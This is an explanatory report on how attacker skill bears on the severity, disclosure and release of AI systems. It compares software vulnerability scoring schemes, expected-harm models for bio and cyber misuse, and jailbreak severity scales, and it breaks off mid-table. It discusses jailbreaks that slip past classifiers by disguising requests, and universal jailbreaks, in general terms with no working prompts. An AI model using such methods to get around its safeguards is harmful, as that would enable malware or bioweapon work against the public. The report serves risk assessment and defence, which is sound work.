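# Attacker Skill in AI Risk Assessment: How the Ease of an Exploit Should Affect Severity, Disclosure and Release

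## What a skill floor is

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents try to stop people from using them for serious harm, such as writing malware or preparing a biological attack, but researchers, hobbyists and criminals keep finding ways around the protections. Some of these methods take a specialist months to work out, while others are a single sentence that anyone can paste into a chat window. Attacker skill is what a person must know or be able to do to exploit a weakness in these protections. Anyone who assesses the risk of an AI system has to decide how much weight to give it. Makers of software, bank cards and bicycle locks faced the same question earlier, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

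### The basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its makers meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse plain requests for malware but comply when the request comes in an unusual form. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines the term more formally in its documentation entry *Vulnerability* as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Implicit policies matter for AI because nobody can write down in advance everything a chatbot ought to refuse.

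An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability. *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as "a technique to breach the security of a network or information system". In the chatbot's case, the exploit is the specific wording that gets it to produce the malware. A flaw can exist in a system for years before anyone has an exploit for it.

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its users, or restricting access. The same model can be released with more or fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company released one underlying model under two names in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive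 security work.

One common safeguard is the *classifier*, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block a request for ransomware but allow a request to debug ordinary code. Because classifiers sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content, Anthropic set Fable 5's to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this buffer a safety margin.

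A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by disguising a request for attack code as something routine. Because of the safety margin, a jailbreak may unlock only harmless work that the classifier was blocking out of caution. Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it unlocks only one specific harmful behaviour. A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests, so the same trick yields ransomware, a break-in and the theft of data. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 at the start of July 2026, it knew of no universal jailbreak for the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* had already said that someone would probably find one eventually.

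*Severity* is a rating of how bad a flaw is judged to be. *Risk* is expected harm, which depends on how often people use the flaw as well as on what each use does. The best-known severity rating for software, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. NIST, the US standards agency, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's adverse impact and its likelihood, as quoted by ND-ISAC, a security group for the US defence industry. For example, a flaw has high severity but low risk if it gives an attacker full control of a computer but exists only in a program that a dozen people run on machines with no internet connection.

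### Three kinds of skill

The *skill floor* of an exploit is the least skill with which someone can carry it through. It has three parts:

- *Discovery skill* is what it takes to find the exploit without being told of it.
- *Reproduction skill* is what it takes to make the exploit work with the recipe in hand.
- *Subject skill* is the knowledge of, say, biology or hacking that a person still needs to turn the model's output into harm.

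While an exploit is secret, an outsider needs all three skills. After publication, an outsider no longer needs the skill to discover it, so the skill floor falls to whatever the other two require.

The parts of a skill floor can differ widely, as a case from New York shows. In September 2004, cyclists there learned that an ordinary ballpoint pen would open some of the most expensive bicycle locks on the market, including several by the leading brand, Kryptonite. A San Francisco cyclist had posted the news on an internet forum. Benjamin Running, a graphic designer in Brooklyn, tried it at home and opened his $90 lock within 30 seconds, as Polgreen reported in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Lock* (2004). Running put a video on his website, and by his own count 125,000 people downloaded it within days. A bicycle mechanic who demonstrated the trick for Polgreen needed less than five seconds. Reproduction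 skill and subject skill were both close to nil, since a thief who has opened the lock only has to ride away.

The trick was old by then. A security expert told Polgreen that the weakness of such locks was well known in security circles. Freedom to Tinker's *Bike Lock Fiasco* (2004), a post on a technology blog, pointed to a 1992 internet message that described a similar technique, and Snopes' *Can Kryptonite brand locks be picked with ordinary Bic pens?* (2004) dates the reported discovery to the same year. There is no record of how much skill the first discovery took. But a great many cyclists owned both a lock of this type and a pen, and hardly any of them thought to try the pen on the lock until somebody showed them. *Bike Lock Fiasco* identified the triggering event as the spread of the knowledge to the general public rather than the discovery.

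One reader who commented on that post owned six Kryptonite locks of various ages and could open only two with a pen, so a recipe can be easy and still unreliable. Another quoted a trade report that a cycling magazine and a BBC programme had already shown the method in the 1990s. According to the report, this had little effect on thieves, because most preferred to force locks with a car jack, which was faster. An easy exploit adds little for people who already have something better. In discussions of AI, *uplift* means how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools already available to them.

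With AI systems, subject skill is often the largest part of the floor. A successful jailbreak gives the attacker text or code, and the remaining work varies by field. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two biology results. In one study, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for current ones, but subject skill refers to this gap between writing a procedure and carrying it out. The gap is narrower in hacking, because the whole operation happens on computers and the model can run much of it.

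Skill at prompting and skill in the subject need not go together. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published with partners in July 2026, explicitly separates the two. One jailbreak might take an experienced prompter weeks to reproduce but then produce finished attack code that a beginner could run. Another might work on the first try but produce a long list of suspected software flaws, mostly false alarms, that only a security expert could sort through.

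Certifiers of smartcards, the chips in bank cards and passports, already separate discovering an attack from reproducing it. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has evaluators score every attack twice. "Identification" covers creating the attack and demonstrating it once. "Exploitation" covers repeating it on another card. ENISA assumes that a different attacker does this, using a step-by-step script from the first phase. A footnote calls this a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share what they know. The general method from which the smartcard rules derive does not separate the two phases. ENISA added the distinction because people who rely on the certificates need to know how much effort an attack takes "once a script is published on the Internet".

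Evaluators then add the two scores together, which hides how much of the difficulty lies in creating the attack and how much in repeating it. On expertise and time alone, an attack that takes an expert more than a month to create, and that a layman can then repeat within an hour, gets 5 + 5 points for identification and 0 + 0 for exploitation. An attack that takes a merely proficient person several days to create, and another proficient person several days to repeat on each later card, gets 2 + 2 and then 2 + 4. Both attacks total 10 points, but publishing the script would let anyone carry out the first, while the second would still take a proficient person several days per card.

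### Other names for the idea

"Skill floor" is not a standard term. The idea appears under several names, none of which covers quite the same ground.

| Name | Where it is used | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack complexity | CVSS | Obstacles in the target that make an exploit harder to carry out |
| Attack potential | Certification of smartcards and other products | Total effort of an attack, with expertise as one factor among several |
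| Ease of weaponization | The draft CJS scale | Effort and prompting skill needed to get from a known recipe to a working attack |
| Discoverability | The draft CJS scale | How easily an attacker can obtain the recipe |
| Novice uplift | Tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models | How much further a model takes a non-specialist than other tools would |

High attack complexity or attack potential means that an exploit is hard, but high ease of weaponization or discoverability means that it is easy. High novice uplift means that the model has supplied some of the subject skill. A novice is a person without specialist training in the field, but each framework sets its own threshold.

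Discoverability depends on both the skill needed to find a jailbreak and whether anyone has disclosed it, so it shouldn't be confused with discovery skill. On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak that took months of specialist work gets the lowest score for discoverability, and so does one that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, however simple it is. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, however hard it was to find. The score can therefore change quickly if someone publishes the jailbreak.

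### What else stands in an attacker's way

Skill is only one of the barriers an attacker faces. CSIS pictures each attacker on a ladder below a gate, which marks the point where a particular harm becomes feasible. The rungs include expertise, money, materials, infrastructure, staff and access, and AI can supply only some of them. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges. The height of the gate reflects only how difficult the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be.

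Ratings often combine these barriers with skill. ENISA's total combines expertise with time, inside knowledge of the product, the number of sample cards and the price of equipment, with equipment above 200,000 euros counted as "bespoke". Anthropic's early outline of ease of weaponization combines skilled prompting with the number of retries. This is reasonable because the barriers can substitute for one another. Someone with money can hire an expert, and ENISA notes that the most specialised laboratory machines often come with a hired operator. Repeated attempts can make up for poor prompting. ENISA's rules let evaluators count complex attack software either as equipment or as time and expertise, provided they do not count it twice.

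Lumping skill together with other barriers can mislead when assessing AI systems, because knowledge can be copied freely and most other things an attacker needs cannot. A jailbreak that is hard only because nobody else has thought of it becomes easy once someone posts it, but if the harm also requires a laboratory, attackers still need to find one. Access is a separate barrier. Prompting skill doesn't help a person who has no account on the model, which is one reason to offer the least restricted models only to selected partners.

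### Failures that nobody intends

Some failures need no skill or intention, which puts them at the bottom of the scale. Several definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* cover weaknesses that someone may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". For example, an ordinary user might paste in an oddly formatted document and receive instructions that the model should have withheld, in which case discovery skill and reproduction skill are both zero.

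Someone who gets a harmful output by accident may still need subject skill to do harm with it. A student who is unexpectedly shown part of a dangerous laboratory procedure, and has neither the training nor the wish to use it, is not much closer to hurting anyone. When the output does harm directly, no subject skill is needed and every user is a potential "attacker". This happens when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to a person who believes it, or when an agent with access to a company's files deletes them in response to an innocent instruction.

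### The decisions at stake

Three decisions depend on how much weight the skill floor gets. The first is what severity rating to give a jailbreak. A company that receives many jailbreak reports has to choose which to fix first, and a government has to choose which deserve its attention. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the industry had no consensus on how to describe a jailbreak's severity, and the scales that have appeared since differ in how they treat skill.

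Another is the date of publication. Software security usually follows coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker of a product first and the public later, after an agreed period of secrecy called an embargo. CERT/CC describes the aim as a balance between helping defenders to act and adding to attackers' advantage. Publishing an easy exploit lets many more people use it, but if discovery skill is also low, others may find it during the embargo, while users are unaware of the danger. Publication also can't be undone, unlike a severity rating, which a company can correct the next day.

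The last is whether a developer may offer a model at all, or must withdraw one already in use, as happened to Fable 5 in June 2026 after a report of a jailbreak reached the US government. Here it matters a great deal whether the low skill floor is for reproducing the jailbreak or for using its output. A jailbreak that anyone can copy may add little to what experts can already do if only they can use its output. But if a jailbreak produces finished attacks, novices can carry them out as soon as an expert turns it into a tool for others, even if only an expert could reproduce the jailbreak itself.

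## How the skill floor changes expected harm

When the skill floor of an exploit drops, more people can use the exploit. How much extra harm follows depends on how many people that adds, how many of them want to hurt anyone, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. A simple formula puts these together:

> Expected harm = the sum, over every skill group at or above the floor, of (people in the group) × (share who try) × (chance of success) × (harm per success)

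The first term counts everyone with a given level of skill, nearly all of whom would never attack anyone. The share who try is the fraction who attempt an attack with the exploit in a given period, such as a year. It depends on malice and on whether people know about the exploit and can access the model. The chance of success covers the whole attempt, from the first prompt to the damage, so it can be low even for a jailbreak that works every time. Harm per success is the average harm a successful attack causes, measured in deaths, dollars or another suitable unit.

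The chance of success falls steeply as an attack gets longer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper on safeguards, illustrates this with a process of many independent steps. It assumes that a person gets each step right 95% of the time with full help from an AI model, and 50% of the time with half the detail. With full help throughout, the person would complete a 50-step process about 8% of the time. If safeguards halve the detail on 40% of the steps, that falls to about two in ten million. Real steps aren't independent, and the paper offers the calculation only as an illustration, but it shows how a novice who is somewhat worse than an expert at every step can be thousands of times less likely to finish.

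The skill floor is a simplification, because in practice an attacker's chance of success falls gradually as skill decreases instead of dropping to zero below a threshold.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people in each skill group tries to do harm with a certain jailbreak each year. Experts succeed 50% of the time, practitioners 10% and novices 1%. The last two columns give the expected harm from everyone at or above the floor. In the first of these columns, every success does 1 unit of harm. In the second, a novice's success does 1 unit, a practitioner's 5 and an expert's 100.

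| Skill floor | People in this group | Attempts by this group | Successes by this group | Expected harm, equal harm per success | Expected harm, unequal harm per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Practitioner | 50,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 7.5 |
| Novice | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 1.55 | 8.5 |

With equal harm, lowering the skill floor from expert to novice multiplies expected harm by 31. Novices fail 99 times out of 100, but there are so many of them that they cause about two-thirds of the total. With unequal harm, the same change raises expected harm by only 70%, because experts still do most of the damage. The skill floor therefore matters most when many people would try and the harm doesn't depend much on who succeeds, and least when a few experts would cause most of the harm.

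A virus that spreads by itself is close to the equal-harm case. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates 2.5 million deaths if a lone attacker's virus sets off an epidemic, whether or not the attacker has a PhD. Hacking has been closer to the unequal case. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Its amateur scenario draws on cases such as a man who diverted $470,000 in invoice payments by posing as a construction company employee. In one of its scenarios for leading state-level hackers, about a million customers lose power and losses run to billions of dollars. However, a jailbreak that produces finished attack code would move hacking towards the equal-harm case, since the code does the same damage whoever runs it.

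Averages also don't show whether harm comes from frequent small attacks or rare large ones. In the last column of the table, the experts' 5 units come from an attack that succeeds about once in 20 years and does 100 units of damage. Someone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophes might give that attack more weight than the average does. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

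### Are skilled people more willing to do harm?

The example assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to try, but they may not be. Experts usually have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. On the other hand, people are more likely to attempt something they know they can do, and some acquire a skill because they already want to misuse it. According to Righetti, the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. If that is right, we can infer little about unskilled people's intentions from how rarely they try, and more of them would try if it became easier.

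Published models differ on whether willingness to attack is linked to skill. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which estimates the expected casualties from a model's instructions for making bioweapons, treats the two as unrelated. It uses the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, which was 30, as a stand-in for how often people would try. Righetti assumes a strong link. Among people able to make a dangerous virus, Righetti's central estimate is that 0.3 per million biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience would try in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 0.01 per million of everyone else.

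These ratios would greatly change the worked example. If practitioners were 3 times as likely to try as novices, and experts 30 times, the equal-harm totals would be 1.5 with the floor at expert, 3 at practitioner and 4 at novice. Lowering the floor from expert to novice would then multiply expected harm by less than 3, rather than 31. If experts were a tenth as willing as everyone else, the same change would multiply it by about 300. The link between skill and intent is therefore one of the most important inputs, but biological attacks are too rare for it to be measured directly.

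Even a strong link may not keep the risk low if the skill floor drops far enough. Righetti considers future AI systems that can coach people through laboratory work and planning an attack. In that scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus rises from 1% to 11%, and the share of the general population from 0.1% to 1%. The share of PhD biologists only doubles, from 20% to 40%. Righetti also assumes that willingness doubles in the two less skilled groups and stays the same among the PhDs.

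The groups comprise about 150,000 PhDs, 20 million graduates and 200 million others. If we multiply Righetti's central estimates for numbers, ability and willingness, leaving aside attackers who would be stopped, PhDs account for about half of the expected attacks before the change and a tenth afterwards. Their share falls even though each able PhD is still five times as likely to try as an able graduate.

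### Easy routes and hired skill

Skilled attackers like easy methods too, so an easy exploit matters for more than the unskilled people it lets in. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) points out that researchers spent a decade on mathematically crafted inputs that fool image-recognition systems, while real attackers typically used crude tricks such as wearing a mask. In the ransomware evidence that Murray and colleagues collected, a software flaw that many groups go after is almost always one that they can exploit with very little code. Many groups also use published exploits, because developing their own is expensive.

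An easy exploit saves experts time, which they can spend on more targets. Suppose that in the unequal-harm version of the example, it lets each expert make two attempts a year instead of one. The experts' contribution rises from 5 to 10 units, an increase larger than the 3.5 units that all the practitioners and novices add together. But where experts already have methods that are just as easy, an accurate estimate would subtract the harm they would have done anyway.

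Ease of use is also not enough to make attackers adopt a tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four things that drive adoption: lower costs, the ability to attack more targets at once, little need for expertise, and better odds of evading defences. AI-written phishing emails seemed to offer all four. Yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group that tracks phishing recorded a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology, but infer that writing the emails probably wasn't the bottleneck. If they are right, lowering the skill needed for one step does little while another step still holds attackers back. These figures predate AI agents that can take over many steps at once, so they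 are weak evidence about attacks today.

Attackers can also buy the skill they lack. In "ransomware as a service", one criminal group writes the malware and rents it to others, known as affiliates, who break into the victims' networks. The first group often also handles the negotiation and the money laundering, in return for about 20% of the ransom. An affiliate who can't write a working exploit can buy one, at a price that Murray and colleagues put at roughly $10,000 to $50,000, depending on how new and reliable it is.

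A formula that counts individuals is a poor fit for organised crime. A gang of ten needs only one member who can reproduce a jailbreak, or enough money to hire someone who can, so the gang is effectively as skilled as its best member or contractor. It would make more sense to count groups instead.

Hiring is harder in biology, because much of the skill comes from laboratory practice and any recruit might go to the police. Some groups would still pay a great deal. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, according to an estimate Righetti cites. Righetti's model leaves out this kind of attacker because it covers only individuals and groups of up to five.

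### Estimates for real attacks

Murray and colleagues use a formula much like the one above: number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage. Nine security experts estimated how much AI would change each term for ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used an AI model to simulate experts. The estimated increase in risk from the AI models of autumn 2025 was largest for amateur phishing, but otherwise the results showed no consistent difference in how much AI helped low-skilled and high-skilled attackers. In the one case that both humans and the AI model estimated, the humans expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

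Counting active criminals avoids having to guess what share of the population would attempt an attack, but it works only for attacks that already happen. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. There have presumably been no such attackers, so any estimate of how many would appear once AI made the attack feasible is a guess. An easy jailbreak creates the same problem, because the people it newly enables have no track record.

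Even for ransomware, which is common and well studied, the number of attackers is hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues assumed there are 700 affiliates worldwide, about 200 of which are groups of around ten people. They estimated that 10 of those groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40, target firms of the right size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through a software flaw. They assumed each group makes 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the central figures gives 2,000 attempts a year, while combining the two low figures gives 75 and combining the two high figures gives 20,000.

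Their model also has no skill floor. It assumes that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI system, on the grounds that even leading models remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. To capture a skill floor, this probability would have to differ between groups of attackers. For a jailbreak that only specialists can reproduce, it might be close to 1 for a state agency and close to 0 for an amateur.

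*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) does include the safeguards, by converting the difficulty of a jailbreak into time. Hired testers try to get answers to a set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how long this takes them. The calculation adds that time to the time an attack would need without safeguards. For example, if a novice would reach a 5% chance of success after 60 days with an unprotected model, and getting around the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach 5%. Fewer people are willing to persist that long. The expected harm is the chance of success, averaged over how long novices would keep going, multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage per success. The calculation then subtracts the harm that would occur if the developer had never released the model.

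Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false. It covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so a universal jailbreak in the simulation improves the odds of people who would have tried anyway but attracts nobody new. If an easy jailbreak made the news and drew more people in, the model would underestimate the harm. In the simulation, risk took three months to cross the developer's limit because the attacks take a long time. A jailbreak that let people launch a damaging attack in an afternoon would leave the developer far less time to react.

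For biology, Righetti estimates that AI coaching of the kind described above would raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, which had a median of 8,000 deaths and a range of 550 to 250,000. The reviewers were responding to Righetti's report and may have anchored on its numbers, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

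Some of these inputs are easier to improve than others. Trials can measure what novices can do with a model's help, although in a small one described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 17 of 20 participants scored zero, so the average depended on three people. No trial can measure how many people would attempt mass murder if it were easier, so that estimate depends on expert judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop of specialists, notes that different groups of experts give different estimates and that checking these against real outcomes remains an unsolved problem.

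## How software security scores attacker skill

People who maintain software have rated its flaws for more than two decades, but their methods treat attacker skill differently. The best-known score mostly leaves skill out, while several others include it in the score. Under the newest US government rules, raters instead judge whether an attacker could automate the attack. Large organisations have more known flaws than they can fix at once, so the choice of method affects which ones they fix first.

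### What CVSS counts

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that supports security incident response teams. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an analyst picks a value for each item on a list of metrics, and a formula turns the values into a score. The core of the list is the *base* metrics, which describe the flaw itself and should hold for every user at any time. One of them records how close an attacker has to get, from anywhere on the internet to physical contact with the machine. Four others describe what else stands in the way:

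- *Attack Complexity* is high if the attacker must defeat a built-in defence, such as one that shuffles a program's memory so that attack code can't find its target. It is also high if the attacker must first obtain a secret specific to each target.
- *Attack Requirements* covers obstacles that nobody put there as a defence. For example, an attack may work only if it wins a race against another process, or only from a position on the network between the victim and a server.
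- *Privileges Required* records what kind of account the attacker needs beforehand: none, an ordinary one or an administrator's.
- *User Interaction* records whether somebody else has to take part, for instance by opening a web page or dismissing a security warning.

None of these is a rating of the attacker. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability" and to ignore how anyone found it, so the skill needed to find it has no effect on the score. Analysts must also assume that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target, including its usual configuration and defences, an assumption already in version 3.1. If an exploit works every time, its complexity is low "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". An exploit that took a specialist a year to devise therefore gets the same complexity value as one that a teenager found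 by accident, if both are reliable and neither has to get past a built-in defence.

Attack Complexity reflects a little reproduction skill, since defeating a defence takes engineering, but that skill barely affects the score. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), version 3.1 gave the same penalty to an attack that had to defeat memory shuffling as to one that only had to be repeated until it won a race, although the first is much harder to build. FIRST split the old metric in two to fix this, but the new formula combines the two again and separates only attacks that face no obstacle of either kind from all others.

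FIRST's calculator gives a score of 9.3 to a flaw that lets a remote attacker take full control of one system without an account or any help from a user. The score drops to 9.2 if the attacker must defeat a built-in defence, win a race condition, or do both. Only the string of abbreviations that analysts publish next to the score shows which of these the attack requires.

Skill has more influence on *Exploit Maturity*, an optional metric in a separate group about current threats. Its values are "attacked", "proof-of-concept" (demonstration code is public, but nobody has reported attacks or tools that make them easier) and "unreported". FIRST includes the metric because easy-to-use public code "increases the number of potential attackers by including those who are unskilled". In the example, the score drops from 9.3 to 8.9 if only demonstration code is public, and to 8.1 if nothing is public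 and no attacks have been reported. The lack of public exploit code can therefore lower the score by 1.2 points, compared with 0.1 for a defence that takes an expert to defeat.

However, most people never see that adjustment, because software makers and the US National Vulnerability Database typically publish only the base score. FIRST leaves it to each user to add information about threats. If nobody does, the formula uses the worst case, in which attacks are under way or tools for them already exist, so the published score is calculated as if someone had already made every exploit easy.

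There is a good argument for leaving attacker skill out of a base score. The score is meant to stay the same over time, but the skill an attack requires can drop within hours when somebody releases a tool. An analyst who had lowered a flaw's score because it was hard to exploit would have to notice the release and correct the score before attackers used the tool. The drawback is that far more people may be able to exploit one flaw than another with the same score.

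### Scales that give points for skill

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, takes the opposite approach. Under its evaluation manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*, evaluators give an attack points on five factors and add them up to get its *attack potential*. The smartcard rules described earlier derive from this manual.

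| Factor | Fewest points | In between | Most points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to two weeks: 2; up to a month: 4 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Easy: 1; moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
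| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; bespoke: 7 | Several bespoke items: 9 |

Suppose an expert (6 points) spends ten days (2) breaking into a firewall, using design documents that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), easy access to the device (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total of 16 falls in the "moderate" band of 14 to 19. If the expert then publishes a script that lets a layman do the same within a day on an ordinary computer, only the point for access remains, and the attack drops to the lowest band, "basic", which ends at 9. Under the manual, once a flaw is public, evaluators count the effort of finding the published method instead of that of the original discovery.

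Evaluators may have to score the same attack several times, because attackers can trade one factor for another. A layman who needs four months gets 13 points for time and none for expertise, while an expert who needs a week gets 1 for time and 6 for expertise. Under the manual, evaluators keep the lowest total, so the score reflects the minimum overall effort the attack requires. Unlike a CVSS score, this score helps determine whether a product is certified. A laboratory certifies a product against attackers up to a stated strength, and a flaw that only stronger attackers could use does not prevent certification.

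Web developers often use the *OWASP Risk Rating Methodology*, from a non-profit organisation for application security. It averages eight factors, each scored up to 9, to get likelihood, which it then combines with impact. One factor is the skill of the attackers, from 1 for no technical skills to 9 for people who can break into systems professionally. The score rises with skill because the factor describes the group expected to attack, and a skilled group is more likely to succeed. It doesn't capture the added concern when a flaw is simple enough for beginners to use. Two other factors, ease of discovery and ease of exploit, come closer to measuring this skill floor, the least skill an attacker needs. Both get 9 points when automated tools are available.

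Averaging gives each factor little influence. Raising the attackers' skill from the lowest value to the highest increases likelihood by one point out of nine. Averaging also doesn't match how the factors work together. The earlier formula for expected harm multiplies the number of attackers, their willingness and their chance of success, so a near-zero value for any of them brings the total close to zero. In an average, high values for other factors can offset a near-zero one.

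The *Common Weakness Scoring System (CWSS)* (2014), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, separately scores the likelihood that an attacker discovers a weakness and the likelihood that an attacker who knows of it and has the necessary access can exploit it. Both are among the "environmental" factors, which combine into a subscore between 0 and 1 that multiplies the rest of the score. A weakness that is hard to find can therefore rank well below an equally damaging one that is easy to find.

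CWSS and CVSS also treat missing information in opposite ways. In CWSS, an analyst who doesn't know how likely discovery is can enter "unknown", which has a weight of 0.5 and generally lowers the score, whereas CVSS assumes the worst case if Exploit Maturity is left blank. CWSS users can also mark a factor "not applicable" to leave it out, so an organisation that doesn't want to rely on flaws staying hidden can exclude discovery. MITRE has since marked this version of CWSS as obsolete.

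### The dispute over discoverability

DREAD, a rating method that Microsoft promoted in the early 2000s, prompted a well-known argument over whether a flaw should get a lower rating because it is hard to find. The name stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In a common version, a team scores each from 0 to 10 and averages the scores. Attacker skill affects two of the five scores, because exploitability covers the effort and expertise an attack needs, and discoverability covers how hard the flaw is to find.

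Critics objected to DREAD's last factor, discoverability, because it rewards secrecy. Suppose two flaws each score 8 on the other four factors. One is on a login page and scores 10 for discoverability, while the other is in an undocumented function and scores 1. Their averages are 8.4 and 6.6, so the second is fixed later, although a blog post about it would make it as dangerous as the first. Scorers are also badly placed to judge discoverability, because they know about a flaw only after somebody has found it and can't tell who else has. Some teams dropped the factor, and others gave every flaw a 10 for it, assuming that somebody would eventually find it.

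The reply is that a team can fix the more obvious flaw first without relying on the other one staying hidden. If two flaws would do equal damage and the team can repair only one this week, it prevents more expected harm by repairing the one that attackers are more likely to find before next week. If every flaw gets a 10, the team can't use the scores to tell which one that is.

I find no way to settle this without asking how long the flaw will stay unrepaired.

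Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each month of finding an obscure flaw and a 20% chance of finding an obvious one. After one month, the obvious flaw is ten times as likely to be known. After a year, the chances are about 22% for the obscure flaw, which is no longer a small risk, and 93% for the obvious one. Low discoverability can therefore justify fixing a flaw second, but it is a poor reason to leave it for years. The chances can also rise suddenly if attackers get better tools for finding flaws. The draft CJS scale for jailbreaks has brought discoverability back as a factor, under the same name.

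### How well the scores predict attacks

CVSS scores come from expert opinion. For version 4.0, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 groups, had specialists compare the groups for severity, and ranked them with an algorithm used to rate chess players. This process did not test whether attackers choose the flaws with high scores.

Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested this in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), using the same study design that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Their cases were about 1,300 flaws that attackers had exploited, according to records from the security company Symantec. Their controls were flaws with similar characteristics, such as the year and the affected software. They drew these from the National Vulnerability Database, a public archive of demonstration exploits and a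 list of about 100 flaws covered by attack kits on criminal markets. They compared how often cases and controls had a high CVSS score, had a public demonstration exploit or appeared in a criminal kit.

They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it has a high score is equivalent to picking flaws at random. Selecting flaws by high score alone reduced risk by about 4%, where risk reduction is roughly the difference in exploitation rates between the flaws selected and the rest. Selecting only high-scoring flaws with public demonstration code reduced risk by more than 40%, and selecting only high-scoring flaws whose exploits were included in a criminal kit reduced it by about 80%.

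The part of the score meant to capture ease of exploitation hardly varied, because most flaws were reachable over a network and needed no login, so it could not have predicted much. The existence of a packaged exploit did predict attacks, and packaging also lowers the skill needed to reproduce an exploit. The study can't show that packaging caused the attacks, since sellers of kits presumably choose flaws that their customers already want. It also used version 2 of CVSS, and Symantec's records mostly reflect mass attacks on ordinary computers, where packaged exploits would matter most.

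The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, rather than its severity. Its third version used more than 1,400 pieces of information about each flaw, according to the Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* FIRST compared that version with CVSS on 139,473 flaws in October 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of them that month, or 2.8%.

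| Rule | Flaws to fix | Of these, exploited | Share of all exploited flaws caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 (4%) | 82% |
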